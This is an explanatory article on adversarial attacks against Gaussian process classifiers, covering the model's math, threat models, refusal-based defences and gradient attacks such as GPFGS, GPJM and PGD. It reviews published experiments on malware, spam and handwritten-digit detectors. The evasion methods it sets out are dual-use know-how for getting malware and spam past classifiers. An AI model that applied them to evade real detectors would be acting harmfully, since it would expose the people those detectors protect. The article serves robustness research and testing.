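# Adversarial attacks on Gaussian process classifiers

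## What a Gaussian process classifier computes

A Gaussian process classifier (GPC) is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes and gives a class probability and a measure of uncertainty for each. It is a kernel method that keeps its training examples and compares every new input with them, whereas a neural network compresses its training data into a fixed set of weights. *RAVEN* (2025), a system for ranking and validating candidate exoplanets, uses a GPC. In *How Wrong Am I?* (2017), Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues trained GPCs to detect malware and spam.

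An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a classifier fail, usually by changing an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The Gaussian process classifier (GPC) is an interesting target for two reasons. Its formulas are short enough that an attacker or defender can work out on paper how the output responds to a change in the input. It also outputs a measure of uncertainty, which might rise when someone has tampered with an input and so reveal the attack. Whether the uncertainty rises depends on how the model computes it.

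### From similarity to a class probability

With two classes, −1 and +1, a GPC models the probability of class +1 indirectly. It assumes a hidden function f, called the latent function, that assigns a real number to every input. A link function then maps that number to a probability between 0 and 1. A latent value of 0 gives a probability of one half, and large positive values give probabilities close to 1. The two usual links are the logistic, σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the probit, Φ(f), the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. They are similar near zero but differ further out. *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) points out that the probit penalizes a badly misclassified training example more heavily.

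Nobody observes f, only inputs and labels, so the model starts from a prior: a probability distribution over functions. A Gaussian process is a distribution of this kind for which the function values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The mean is normally zero, which amounts to a probability of one half everywhere before any data arrive. The covariance comes from the kernel, a function of two inputs that sets how strongly their latent values go together. The most common choice, and the one in nearly all the attack experiments, is the RBF kernel:

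k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance between the inputs, ℓ is the lengthscale and s² is the signal variance. Inputs much closer together than ℓ have nearly equal latent values, and inputs several lengthscales apart have nearly independent ones. The signal variance sets how far the latent function typically is from zero. With s² = 25 the prior standard deviation is 5, and σ(5) is 0.993, so class probabilities under this prior are often close to 0 or 1. In practice people choose both settings by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the model's probability of the observed labels, averaged over the latent function.

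Training then applies Bayes' rule. The posterior over the latent values at the training inputs is proportional to the prior times one link term per label, σ(yᵢfᵢ). In regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior is Gaussian and can be computed exactly. In classification, each link term reduces the density where its latent value has the wrong sign, so the posterior is skewed and has no convenient formula. Nearly every practical GPC therefore approximates it with a Gaussian, with mean vector m and a covariance matrix.

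Once that Gaussian is in hand, prediction at a new input x* is mechanical. Write K for the matrix of kernel values between training inputs and k* for the vector of kernel values between x* and each training input. Then

latent mean: μ* = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ m

latent variance: v* = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹ k*

where W is a diagonal matrix with one entry per training example, recording how tightly that example's label pins down its latent value. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, note that the equations keep the same general form whichever of the common approximations produced the Gaussian. An analysis of one GPC therefore often carries over to another with different numbers plugged in. (For more than two classes the model has one latent value per class and a link that turns them into probabilities adding up to one.)

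The last step averages the link function over the Gaussian with mean μ* and variance v*. For the probit link the average has a closed form, which Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, give as

p(class +1) = Φ(μ* / √(1 + v*))

For the logistic link, the predictive probability has no closed form, but it is approximately σ(μ* / √(1 + πv*/8)). The tutorial *Gaussian processes* (2020) derives this approximation by replacing the logistic link with a probit link inside the integral.

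Both expressions exceed one half exactly when the latent mean μ* is positive. The two-class decision therefore depends only on the sign of μ*, and the variance only pulls the probability towards one half. An attacker who just wants to change the decision can ignore the variance. Nickisch and Rasmussen observe that a larger mean with a suitably larger variance gives exactly the same probability. A defender who looks only at the probability therefore can't tell a modest, well-supported latent mean from a large, poorly supported one.

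### Approximating the posterior

The Gaussian that stands in for the true posterior depends on the inference method. The oldest of the standard methods is Laplace's, which Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, applied to this model with a logistic link. It finds the single most probable setting of the latent values, the mode, and fits a Gaussian whose curvature matches the posterior there. Because the log posterior is concave it has only one peak, and Newton's method finds it quickly. The standard textbook, Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, works through the method in its third chapter, and the lecture slides by Bortolussi, *Computational Statistics Gaussian Processes*, reproduce the derivation. At the mode the latent mean simplifies to a weighted sum of kernel values:

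μ* = Σᵢ k(x*, xᵢ) (tᵢ − πᵢ)

with tᵢ equal to 1 for class +1 and 0 for class −1, and πᵢ = σ(fᵢ) the fitted probability at training example i. Examples of class +1 push the latent mean up and examples of class −1 push it down. An example that the model already explains well has a weight near zero. The entries of W are πᵢ(1 − πᵢ).

Expectation propagation (EP) gives each label its own Gaussian factor and updates the factors one at a time. For each update, it replaces the factor with the exact link term, computes the resulting mean and variance, and then sets a new Gaussian factor that reproduces them. It cycles through the factors until they stop changing. Kuss and Rasmussen could not prove that the procedure always converges, but they never saw it fail to.

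Kuss and Rasmussen illustrate the difference between Laplace and EP with a single training example of class +1, a probit link and a prior variance of 25. The true posterior at that input has mean 3.91 and variance 9.70, but its peak is at 1.85. Laplace's Gaussian is centred on the peak with a variance of about 5.5, and it puts 21% of its mass below zero, compared with 6% for the true posterior. EP matches the true mean and variance exactly in this case. The predicted probability of class +1 at that input is 0.77 with Laplace and 0.88 with EP, while the exact value is 0.91. Laplace is underconfident here, and they argue that this is systematic, because in high dimensions the posterior's mode stays near the origin while its mass moves away.

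Variational methods choose the Gaussian that maximizes a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, which is the same as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch between distributions) from the Gaussian to the posterior. This divergence becomes very large if the Gaussian puts mass where the posterior has almost none, so the best fit tends to be too narrow, and Nickisch and Rasmussen found the predictions slightly overconfident. EP approximately minimizes the divergence in the other direction, as *Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs* (2020) explains, but it has no single objective to optimize.

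All the methods so far handle matrices with one row per training example, so their computation grows with the cube of the number of examples. A sparse approximation reduces this computation by summarizing the training set with M inducing points. In the variational version, which *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes, the optimizer fits a Gaussian over the latent values at those points. The computation per batch of b examples is then on the order of bM² + M³, according to *Graph and Simplicial Complex Prediction Gaussian Process via the Hodgelet Representations* (2025). *RAVEN* uses this variational sparse approximation.

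The choice is still open in current work. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) lists Laplace, variational inference and EP as what standard GPCs rely on, then sidesteps all three with a construction that converts the labels into real-valued targets and runs exact regression on them. *Modernizing full posterior inference for surrogate modeling of categorical-output simulation experiments* (2025) complains that methods which replace integration with maximization lose some of the uncertainty that made the model attractive, and returns to sampling. The complaint matters for security too, because any defence that watches the latent variance is watching an approximation. (Patanè and colleagues have measured how the inference method changes robustness.)

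### Two training points, worked through

The following example is small enough to check by hand. The classifier has two training points, (−1, 0) in class −1 and (1, 0) in class +1. It uses an RBF kernel with lengthscale 1 and signal variance 25, a logistic link and the Laplace approximation.

The squared distance between the training points is 4, so the kernel value between them is 25·e^(−2) = 3.38, and each has a kernel value of 25 with itself. By symmetry the fitted latent values are −a and +a for some a. The weight of the positive example is 1 − σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^a), and that of the negative example is the same with the sign reversed. The condition for the mode becomes

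a = (25 − 3.38) / (1 + e^a)

and its solution is a ≈ 2.19. The weights are therefore ±0.101, and each diagonal entry of W is 0.101 × 0.899 = 0.0909, with inverse 11.0.

Now take the test point (0.5, 0.5). Its squared distance is 0.5 to the positive example and 2.5 to the negative one, which gives kernel values of 25·e^(−0.25) = 19.47 and 25·e^(−1.25) = 7.16. The latent mean is

0.101 × (19.47 − 7.16) ≈ 1.24

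For the variance, the matrix K + W⁻¹ has 36.0 on the diagonal and 3.38 off it. Its eigenvalues are 39.39, for the direction in which both entries move together, and 32.62, for the direction in which they move oppositely. The two kernel values add up to 26.63 and differ by 12.31, so

v* = 25 − 26.63²/(2 × 39.39) − 12.31²/(2 × 32.62) = 25 − 9.00 − 2.32 ≈ 13.7

Finally, √(1 + π × 13.7/8) is 2.52, and the averaged probability of class +1 is σ(1.24/2.52) ≈ 0.62. Applying the link to the latent mean without averaging would have given 0.78, and the difference is due entirely to the variance.

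### Why the variance grows away from the data

The same arithmetic at other inputs gives the following values.

| Input | Latent mean | Latent variance | Link applied to the mean | Averaged probability of class +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a training point | 2.19 | 7.6 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.24 | 13.7 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 13.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (2, 0) | 1.50 | 18.6 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
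| (4, 0) | 0.03 | 25.0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The pattern in the variance column follows from the formula. Under an RBF kernel, the first term, k(x*, x*), equals the signal variance at every input. The second term is the reduction due to the training data, and it depends on x* only through the kernel values in k*, which decay very fast with distance from the training examples. At (4, 0), three lengthscales from the positive example, the larger of the two kernel values is 0.28, down from 25 at the example itself. The reduction there is about 0.002, so the variance is almost exactly at its prior level. The latent mean approaches zero for the same reason.

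An averaged probability of one half can therefore result from evidence on both sides that cancels, as at the origin, or from almost no evidence, as at (4, 0). The latent variance, which is 13.3 at the origin and 25 at (4, 0), separates the two cases. It also separates (0.5, 0.5) from (2, 0), which have almost the same probability.

Grosse and colleagues built their defence on this property. They expected adversarial inputs to lie further from the training data than ordinary ones, and so to have a higher latent variance. With an RBF kernel, latent variance does rise with distance from the training data. But the assumption that adversarial inputs lie further away is an empirical guess that the formulas don't guarantee, since an attacker can look for inputs that stay near the data. The property also depends on the kernel, and Gaussian processes with other kernels can behave differently.

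### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Grosse and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input x + δ that the classifier assigns to a different class from x, where δ is a perturbation the attacker tries to keep as small as possible. Patanè and colleagues instead fix a region around x and call the classifier robust there if it makes the same decision at every point in the region as it does at x. The region contains an adversarial example exactly when the classifier is not robust in it.

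Either way somebody has to decide what "small" means, and the perturbation budget does that by capping the size of δ. Three measures are in common use:

- L0 counts the features that change, no matter by how much.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature.

The L0, L2 and L-infinity measures can give very different sizes for the same change. Take an image of 28 × 28 pixels with brightness running from 0 to 1. Flipping one pixel from black to white has size 1 under all three. Shifting every pixel by 0.1, which a person may barely notice, has an L-infinity size of only 0.1, but an L2 size of 2.8 and an L0 size of 784. The type of data often determines which measure makes sense. The malware set of Grosse and colleagues has 1,223 features that are either present or absent, so the natural measure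 is L0, the number of features the attacker has to switch.

For a GPC with an RBF kernel, the L2 size of a perturbation is especially relevant because the kernel depends only on the Euclidean distance between inputs. A small L-infinity budget can still allow a large Euclidean distance. With a lengthscale of 1, shifting all 784 pixels of a training image by 0.1 reduces the kernel value between the shifted image and the original to 2% of the maximum.

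## What the attacker knows, may change and wants

A perturbation budget is one part of a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows about the classifier, what they can change and what they are trying to achieve. A tester should write down the threat model before running any attack, because the same GPC can withstand one attacker and fail against another. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) complained in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that published attacks rested on diverse and possibly unrealistic assumptions about the attacker's strength. Suciu's slides on the work give figures for an attack that corrupts the training data of an Android malware classifier. Assuming that the attacker could change every feature overstated the practical success rate by 36%. Hiding 90% of the training set from the attacker reduced the success rate by 50%.

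### What the attacker knows

An attacker with full (white-box) access can compute everything the classifier computes. For a GPC this means having the training examples, because every prediction uses them, whereas for a neural network the weights are enough. The attacker also has the kernel's settings, the vector K⁻¹m and the matrix W. Under the Laplace approximation, the sign of each entry of K⁻¹m reveals the label of the corresponding example. A hospital that shares a working copy of a GPC trained on patient records therefore shares the records too. Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018), in *Killing four birds with one Gaussian process*, cite the frequent use of Gaussian processes in medicine as a reason to study such leaks. A sparse approximation reduces the exposure, because the model then stores only inducing points.

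The 2021 conference version of the paper sorts attackers by whether they have the training data and the lengthscales. An attacker with both has full access. An attacker with only the data can try to recover the lengthscales (model reverse engineering), and one with only the lengthscales can try to find out which examples were used in training (membership inference). An attacker with neither has to do both, which amounts to copying the model (model stealing).

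Other attackers can only send inputs and read the outputs. The threat model then has to specify which outputs they see, because a service might return only the class, the class probability, or the latent mean and variance. The mean and variance reveal the most, since many combinations of them give the same probability.

An attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, compute the attack on the substitute and apply the result to the real GPC. Grosse, Smith and Backes computed their evasion attacks, which change an input to get it misclassified, on neural networks, linear support vector machines (a simpler kind of classifier) and a substitute GPC. They say this attacker does not know the training data, but in an earlier version of the paper the evasion attacker knows all of it. A substitute trained on the victim's own examples is likely to be a closer copy than one trained on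 a fresh sample, so the two descriptions imply attacks of different strength.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, measured how much partial knowledge weakens an attack on a Bayesian neural network, not a GPC. Their model rates wines from 11 chemical measurements, and the attacker reports slightly false measurements to move a wine's predicted rating to a target of 3. Not knowing the network's architecture barely weakened the attack. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker who knew only the seven most informative features missed the target by 0.43 (root mean squared error). The error was 0.73 for an attacker with a third of the training data and 1.36 for one who knew only the seven least informative features. Hiding the important features weakened the attack most, and security companies often keep features secret while the algorithm is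 public.

### The FAIL table

Suciu and colleagues describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL: knowledge of the features, of the algorithm and of the training instances, and leverage, which is control over the feature values. Grosse, Smith and Backes apply the scheme to five attacks on a GPC. The following table restates their ticks and crosses in words.

| Attack | Features | Algorithm | Training instances | Leverage |
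|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | known | unknown | unknown | free to change inputs |
| Lengthscale extraction | unknown | known | unknown | constrained |
| Kernel extraction | unknown | known | unknown | free to change inputs |
| Membership inference | unknown | known | known | constrained |
| Model stealing | unknown | known | unknown | free to change inputs |

According to the original caption, a tick means "known" or "is altered". But in the leverage column, the evasion attacker, who changes all the features, has a cross, and the membership attacker, who changes nothing, has a tick. The ticks match the accompanying text only if they stand for constrained changes, which is the reading used in the table above. *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) uses "leverage" in the opposite sense. Its attacker has "full leverage",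 meaning complete access to the test input.

Some other entries in the table simplify the experiments. The lengthscale attacker knows that the model is a GPC with an RBF kernel, and may know anywhere from none to all of the training data. The kernel attacker knows only that the model is a GPC, and feeds it an input of all zeros and another of all ones. The membership attacker is a deliberate worst case who already has a large part of the training set, labelled as training data. The table lists this attacker as knowing the algorithm, although Grosse, Smith and Backes write that the attack is not tailored to the algorithm.

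### What the attacker may change

Images give the attacker the most freedom. Each pixel can take any brightness within a fixed range, and a small change to all of them still produces a picture. The change must not alter what the picture shows. The earlier version of *Killing four birds* defines this condition with an oracle, an ideal labeller who still gives the changed input its original label. In practice, a cap on the L-infinity or L2 size of the change replaces the oracle. Smith and colleagues argue that the measure should also reflect what the attacker can reach. They use L0 because someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a lot.

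An attacker has less freedom with spam. The spam data in *How Wrong Am I?* have 57 features, of which 54 are frequencies of words and characters and three describe runs of capital letters. A spammer writes the whole message and can influence all 57, but not independently. Adding words to raise one frequency makes the email longer and so lowers the others. An attack that adjusts each feature separately may therefore produce a combination of values that no email could have. The altered email also has to keep its sales pitch.

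Attackers have the least freedom when changing malware with binary features. In the PDF malware set of *How Wrong Am I?*, a feature can only appear or disappear, so no change to it is small. An attacker can often add a harmless element to a file, but removing one may stop the malicious part from working. A realistic threat model therefore treats additions and deletions differently and requires a check that the edited file still runs. The GPJM attack of Grosse and colleagues, which changes one feature at a time, caps the number of changes but has no such rule. As printed, the algorithm sets each chosen feature to +1 or −1, and −1 has no meaning if 0 marks an absent feature. On average, the attack changed 2.02 features per misclassified malware example, compared with 6.85 for spam. These averages describe how sensitive the classifier is, but don't show whether anyone could build the corresponding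 files.

When features are binary, switching n of them moves the input by a squared Euclidean distance of n, so the RBF kernel value between the original and the edited file falls to e^(−n/2ℓ²) of its maximum. Grosse, Smith and Backes trained GPCs on malware from the same collection with lengthscales of 0.5 and 1.9. Switching two features reduces the kernel value to 76% of its maximum at the longer lengthscale and to 2% at the shorter one. At the shorter lengthscale, the training examples that the file resembled can then have almost no influence on its prediction, and its latent mean may drop to about zero.

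### What the attacker wants

The easiest goal is any wrong decision, which for two classes means pushing the latent mean across zero. Smith and colleagues argue that the main threat is an attacker who turns a confidently classified input into a confident misclassification. In their example of a self-driving car at a traffic light, an attacker gains nothing by making the car 55% confident that the light is green, because the car should still stop at that confidence. The attack becomes dangerous when it changes 99% confidence in red to 99% confidence in green.

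The argument is convincing for systems that act only when they are confident, but the relevant threshold is the one at which the system acts. Many systems act on every decision, so crossing the decision boundary is enough. If a spam filter delivers every message with a spam probability below 50%, it delivers a message at 49% just as it does one at 1%. Requiring the original input to be classified confidently also excludes borderline inputs, which a spammer with several drafts would try first.

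Confidence is awkward to define. Smith and colleagues show the difficulty with logistic regression, where the latent value is a weighted sum of the features. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, changing one moves the latent value by at most the size of its weight. Raising the probability from 5% to 95% takes a change of 5.89 in the latent value. (Their own illustration uses 2.94, which is half that distance.) Stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights, can shrink the weights until their sizes add up to less than 5.89. The classifier then passes the test, because no attacker can move the probability from 5% to 95% even by changing every feature, but it passes only because its predictions are no longer confident.

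They therefore set the thresholds relative to the classifier, at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the latent means of the training points, and ask how many features an attacker must change to get from one to the other. They prove a lower bound on that number. The percentiles correct for regularization, but a prediction that counts as "confident" under them can still be very uncertain. On one synthetic data set the two thresholds are only 0.321 apart, which under the logistic link changes the probability by at most 8 percentage points, for example from 46% to 54%.

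Some attackers want to change the uncertainty itself. Raising it can make a system refuse good inputs, and lowering it can make the system accept inputs it should refuse. Arce and colleagues did both to a Bayesian neural network trained on handwritten digits. With an L2 budget of 0.5, they nearly erased the difference in uncertainty between digits and images of letters, which the network hadn't been trained on. When they kept only the images with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy was far lower than without the attack. Raising the uncertainty on digits was easier than lowering it on letters. It isn't clear how well these results apply to a GPC, but with an RBF kernel the attacker at least knows to move inputs away from the training data to raise the latent variance and towards the data to lower it.

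An attacker may also want private information about the model, such as its lengthscale or training examples, and need not change any of the model's decisions to get it.

### When the classifier may refuse an input

The operator of a GPC can have it leave inputs unclassified when its predictions are uncertain. Grosse and colleagues rejected inputs whose latent variance fell outside the interval containing 95% of the latent variances of unmodified test inputs, and they applied a separate rule of the same kind to the latent mean. By construction, each rule rejects about 5% of the unmodified inputs. Grosse, Smith and Backes rejected an input when its latent mean was zero.

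On Drebin, the Android malware set that Suciu also used, refusal lowered the accuracy of a GPC with a lengthscale of 0.5 from 94% to 54.4%. This is probably because many ordinary test inputs were so far from every training example, relative to the lengthscale, that their latent mean was practically zero.

A classifier can't be fooled if it refuses to classify enough inputs. Grosse, Smith and Backes describe one that assigns a class only inside a small ball around each training example and refuses all other inputs. They choose the radius so that every input in a ball belongs to that example's class. An attacker can then get a different class only by moving the input into another example's ball, where that class is correct. A Gaussian process works like this only if no input is similar to two training examples at once. The kernel matrix is then the identity, and no training example affects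 the prediction near any other, so the model has learned no general pattern.

They conclude that learning makes a Gaussian process vulnerable to evasion, because a model that generalizes assigns classes outside the balls. The proof doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a class assigned outside the balls may well be correct. The theorem rules out this particular guarantee, but it doesn't show that every trained GPC has adversarial examples.

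Whether a refusal defeats the attack depends on what the system does with the refused input. A spammer has probably failed if the mail server holds refused messages for a person to check, but a malware author has succeeded if the virus scanner lets refused files run. An attacker who wants to block someone else's legitimate messages may aim for refusal. The outcome also depends on whether the attacker knows the rule for refusing inputs. Grosse and colleagues left adaptive attackers to later work, so their detection results apply only to attackers who did not try to avoid refusal.

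### What a report of an attack must state

Anyone who reports an attack on a GPC should state:

- the kernel, its settings, the link function, the inference method and any inducing points, and which of these the attacker knew;
- whether the attacker had the training data, and whether the tester assumed that nobody had tampered with it;
- for an attacker who sees only outputs, which outputs and how many queries;
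- for a substitute, what kind of model it was and how far its training data overlapped with the victim's;
- which features could change, in which direction and by how much, and how the tester scaled them, since a lengthscale means nothing without the scale;
- how the tester checked that the changed input was still a working file, a readable email or a picture of the same thing;
- which inputs the attack started from, and whether the classifier had classified them correctly and confidently;
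- the threshold for success, as a class probability as well as a latent mean;
- the refusal rule, the share of unmodified inputs it refuses, whether the attacker knew it, and whether a refusal counts as success or failure.

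## Finding an adversarial input with gradients, substitute models or queries

An attacker with full access to a GPC can calculate analytically which way to move an input. The sign of the latent mean determines the class in two-class problems, and the latent mean is a weighted sum of kernel values that is easy to differentiate. An attacker without that access can take gradients from a substitute model or estimate them by querying the classifier. All these searches are local because they use only the gradient near the current input. With an RBF kernel, that gradient often points away from the other class, so a failed search is weak evidence that a GPC is robust.

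### Differentiating the latent mean

Write the latent mean as μ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with weights w = K⁻¹m. The weights are fixed once training ends, so only the kernel values change when x moves. For the RBF kernel, the derivative with respect to feature j of the input is

∂k(x, xᵢ)/∂xⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − xⱼ) k(x, xᵢ) / ℓ²

and adding up the training examples gives

∇μ(x) = (1/ℓ²) Σᵢ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (xᵢ − x)

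Each term is a vector from x to a training example, scaled by that example's weight and kernel value. A step along the gradient moves x toward examples with positive weights and away from those with negative weights. Because the kernel decays quickly with distance, a few nearby examples usually determine the direction.

Under the Laplace approximation the weights are wᵢ = tᵢ − πᵢ, the label minus the fitted probability. Grosse and colleagues instead derive the mean for regression, where the weights are K⁻¹y with y the vector of labels, and then pass the result through a link function. The two sets of weights can give quite different directions. For two nearly identical training inputs with opposite labels, whose kernel value is 24.9 with each other and 25 with themselves, the regression form gives weights of ±10, whereas an isolated example gets 0.04. Under Laplace the pair gets about ±0.49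 and the isolated example about 0.09, since no Laplace weight can exceed 1 in size. An attacker who used the regression form would follow the slope of a different classifier, one dominated by a few contradictory training examples.

The Laplace form is also easier to compute because tᵢ − πᵢ doesn't require inverting K, which sparse features can make impossible. Grosse and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse in that case. For expectation propagation or a variational method, the right weights are again those of the fitted model, K⁻¹m.

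### When the mean is enough

An attacker who only wants to change the two-class decision can ignore the variance because both link functions are symmetric, with σ(−f) = 1 − σ(f) and the same for the probit. Whatever the variance, the averaged probability is therefore exactly one half when the latent mean is zero, above one half when the mean is positive, and below one half when it is negative. Grosse and colleagues give essentially this argument in their appendix.

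It breaks down at any other threshold. Take the earlier example of a classifier with two training points, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). At (0.5, 0) the latent mean is 1.41 and the probability of class +1 is 0.65. At (2, 0) the mean is higher, 1.50, but the variance is higher too and the probability is only 0.63. A system that acts above 0.64 would act on (0.5, 0) and not on (2, 0). An attacker facing such a system has to differentiate the probability itself. With s = √(1 + πv/8), the averaged probability is approximately σ(μ/s), and

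∇(μ/s) = ∇μ/s − (πμ / 16s³) ∇v

The variance term disappears where μ = 0, so the gradients of the mean and of the probability point the same way near the decision boundary. They can differ a lot at points further from it.

With three or more classes, even the predicted class can depend on the latent variance. Suppose the latent values of classes A and C are fixed at 0.1 and 0, while class B's has mean 0 and variance 100. In about half of the draws, B's latent value is far above the others and B gets nearly all the probability. In the rest, it gets almost none. Averaged over the draws, the probabilities are 0.47 for B, 0.28 for A and 0.25 for C, so the classifier chooses B although A has the highest latent mean.

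Arce and colleagues propose a search that covers these cases. The attacker picks any average over the model's predictions, such as the probability of one class, and a target value for it. At each iteration, the attacker draws samples from the posterior to estimate how far the average is from the target, and separate samples to estimate the average's gradient. The search direction is the product of the two estimates, which would be biased if both used the same samples. Their experiments use linear regression and neural networks. For a GPC, the attacker could draw the latent value as μ(x) + √v(x)·z, with z from a standard normal, and differentiate that expression.

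### GPFGS and GPJM

Grosse and colleagues adapted two attacks on neural networks to the GPC. GPFGS comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and changes every feature at once by the same amount ε:

1. Compute the latent mean μ(x). Set c to +1 if it is positive and to −1 if it is negative.
2. Compute ∇μ(x) and keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Set x′ = x − c·ε·sign(∇μ(x)).
4. Clip x′ to the range of valid feature values and check whether μ(x′) has the opposite sign to μ(x).

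Using the gradient's sign makes sense for an L-infinity budget, which lets each feature change by at most ε. If the latent mean were a linear function, this step would move it as far as the budget allows.

GPJM comes from the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) and is meant for L0 budgets:

1. Compute ∇μ(x) and set to zero the entries of features already changed.
2. Pick the feature with the largest remaining entry in absolute value.
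3. Set that feature to its highest or lowest value, whichever moves the latent mean towards the other class.
4. Stop if the decision has changed. Give up if the number of changed features exceeds a limit. Otherwise start again from the new input.

The factor c in GPFGS and the matching choice of direction in GPJM correct the versions printed in *How Wrong Am I?*. There, GPFGS adds ε·sign(∇μ) whatever the input's current class, and GPJM uses the sign of the gradient in the same way. Following the gradient always raises the latent mean, which is right for an input in class −1 but pushes an input in class +1 deeper into its own class.

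### A first attack on the two-point classifier

At (0.5, 0.5) the two-point classifier has a latent mean of 1.24, so the decision is class +1. The arrows from the input to the positive and the negative example are (0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). With the same weights and kernel values as in the earlier calculation, the gradient is

∇μ = 0.101 × 19.47 × (0.5, −0.5) − 0.101 × 7.16 × (−1.5, −0.5) ≈ (2.07, −0.62)

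GPFGS with ε = 0.6 lowers the first feature and raises the second, and so reaches (−0.1, 1.1). The kernel values there are 7.46 and 9.10, and the latent mean is 0.101 × (7.46 − 9.10) ≈ −0.17. The attack has worked. (With the sign as printed, the step would have gone to (1.1, −0.1) and raised the latent mean to 2.2.)

The change has a Euclidean length of 0.6 × √2 = 0.85. The decision boundary is the vertical axis, only 0.5 away. Some of the waste is overshoot, since a step just over 0.5 would have been enough, but most of it comes from the second feature. Written out, the latent mean is

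μ(x₁, x₂) = 2.53 · e^(−x₂²/2) · (e^(−(x₁−1)²/2) − e^(−(x₁+1)²/2))

The second feature, x₂, enters the latent mean only through a positive factor, so changing it cannot flip the decision. Its gradient entry is negative (−0.62) because raising x₂ shrinks the mean towards zero, and taking signs gives this entry the same weight as the first feature's 2.07. Once the input has crossed the boundary, raising x₂ weakens the attack because it shrinks a negative mean. Changing only the first feature would have given a latent mean of −0.27.

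An attacker limited by L2 distance would step along the gradient rather than its signs, and would cross the boundary after moving 0.52. GPJM would change only the first feature. If the features run from −1 to 1, it would set that feature to −1, a Euclidean distance of 1.5, and the latent mean would drop to −1.9. How fragile the classifier looks therefore depends on how the attack distributes its changes across the features.

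### Taking many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones. If a step takes the input outside the permitted region, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point before recomputing the gradient. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each feature to within ε of its original value, and for an L2 budget, it means shrinking the whole change to length ε.

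On the two-point classifier, PGD with sign steps of 0.2 and an L-infinity budget of 0.6 also reaches (−0.1, 1.1), after three steps. The first feature is then at the limit of its budget and stays there. The latent mean is now negative, which reverses the sign of the gradient for the second feature, so PGD lowers that feature in the following steps. After eight steps the input is at (−0.1, 0.1), with a latent mean of −0.30 and a change of length 0.72, so the attack is stronger and the change shorter than after three steps.

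Practitioners have to choose the step size and the number of steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tests kernel machines, which are close relatives of the GPC, using 100 steps of a tenth of the budget. It also runs AutoPGD, a version that adjusts its own step size, and reports the lower of the two accuracies. Making each step a fixed multiple of the raw gradient is a poor choice for a GPC, because the gradient can differ by many orders of magnitude between inputs. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) avoids this by scaling each step so that the most-changed feature moves by a set amount. For an image, that amount starts at 5 to 10 grey levels and grows with the square root of the step number.

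### What the 2017 experiments found

Grosse and colleagues tested these attacks on four two-class tasks: handwritten 3s against 8s, handwritten 1s against 9s, PDF malware detection and spam detection. They trained GPCs with an RBF kernel, support vector machines, and neural networks with two hidden layers, and used the last two as substitutes.

They also built an unusual substitute based on a Gaussian process latent variable model (GPLVM), which compresses each input to a few coordinates (6 for most tasks and 32 for spam) without using the labels. They trained the first half of a neural network to reproduce those coordinates and the second half to predict the class from them, then joined the halves. The result is an ordinary network that is easy to differentiate and whose internal representation imitates the GPLVM's. The paper calls it a GPDNN, a name used elsewhere for a neural network with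 a Gaussian process as its last layer. They built a similar network to copy the internal representation of a linear support vector machine.

The following table gives the GPC's accuracy, in percent, under some of the attacks Grosse and colleagues tested. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack searches iteratively for the smallest change that makes the substitute model misclassify the input.

| Attack | 3 against 8 | 1 against 9 | Malware | Spam |
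|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 92.7 |
| GPFGS on the GPC, ε = 0.1 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 35.6 |
| GPJM on the GPC | 72.9 | 97.4 | 67.5 | 39.0 |
| FGSM on an ordinary network, ε = 0.1 | 93.1 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 7.0 |
| JSMA on an ordinary network | 90.8 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 5.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 on an ordinary network | 54.4 | 99.8 | – | 71.6 |
| JSMA on the GPLVM copy | 93.8 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 21.1 |
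| Carlini–Wagner L2 on the GPLVM copy | 53.2 | 56.6 | – | 62.2 |

When GPJM succeeded on digits, it changed an average of only 2.76 pixels for 3 against 8 and 1.47 for 1 against 9. Like the averages for malware and spam, these leave out the failures. The GPC still classified 97.4% of the altered digits correctly on 1 against 9, so the average of 1.47 covers at most 2.6% of them and doesn't show that flipping one or two pixels is generally enough. On malware, GPJM fooled other models more often than the GPC it attacked. The linear support vector machine classified 21.9% of the altered files correctly, compared with 67.5% for the GPC.

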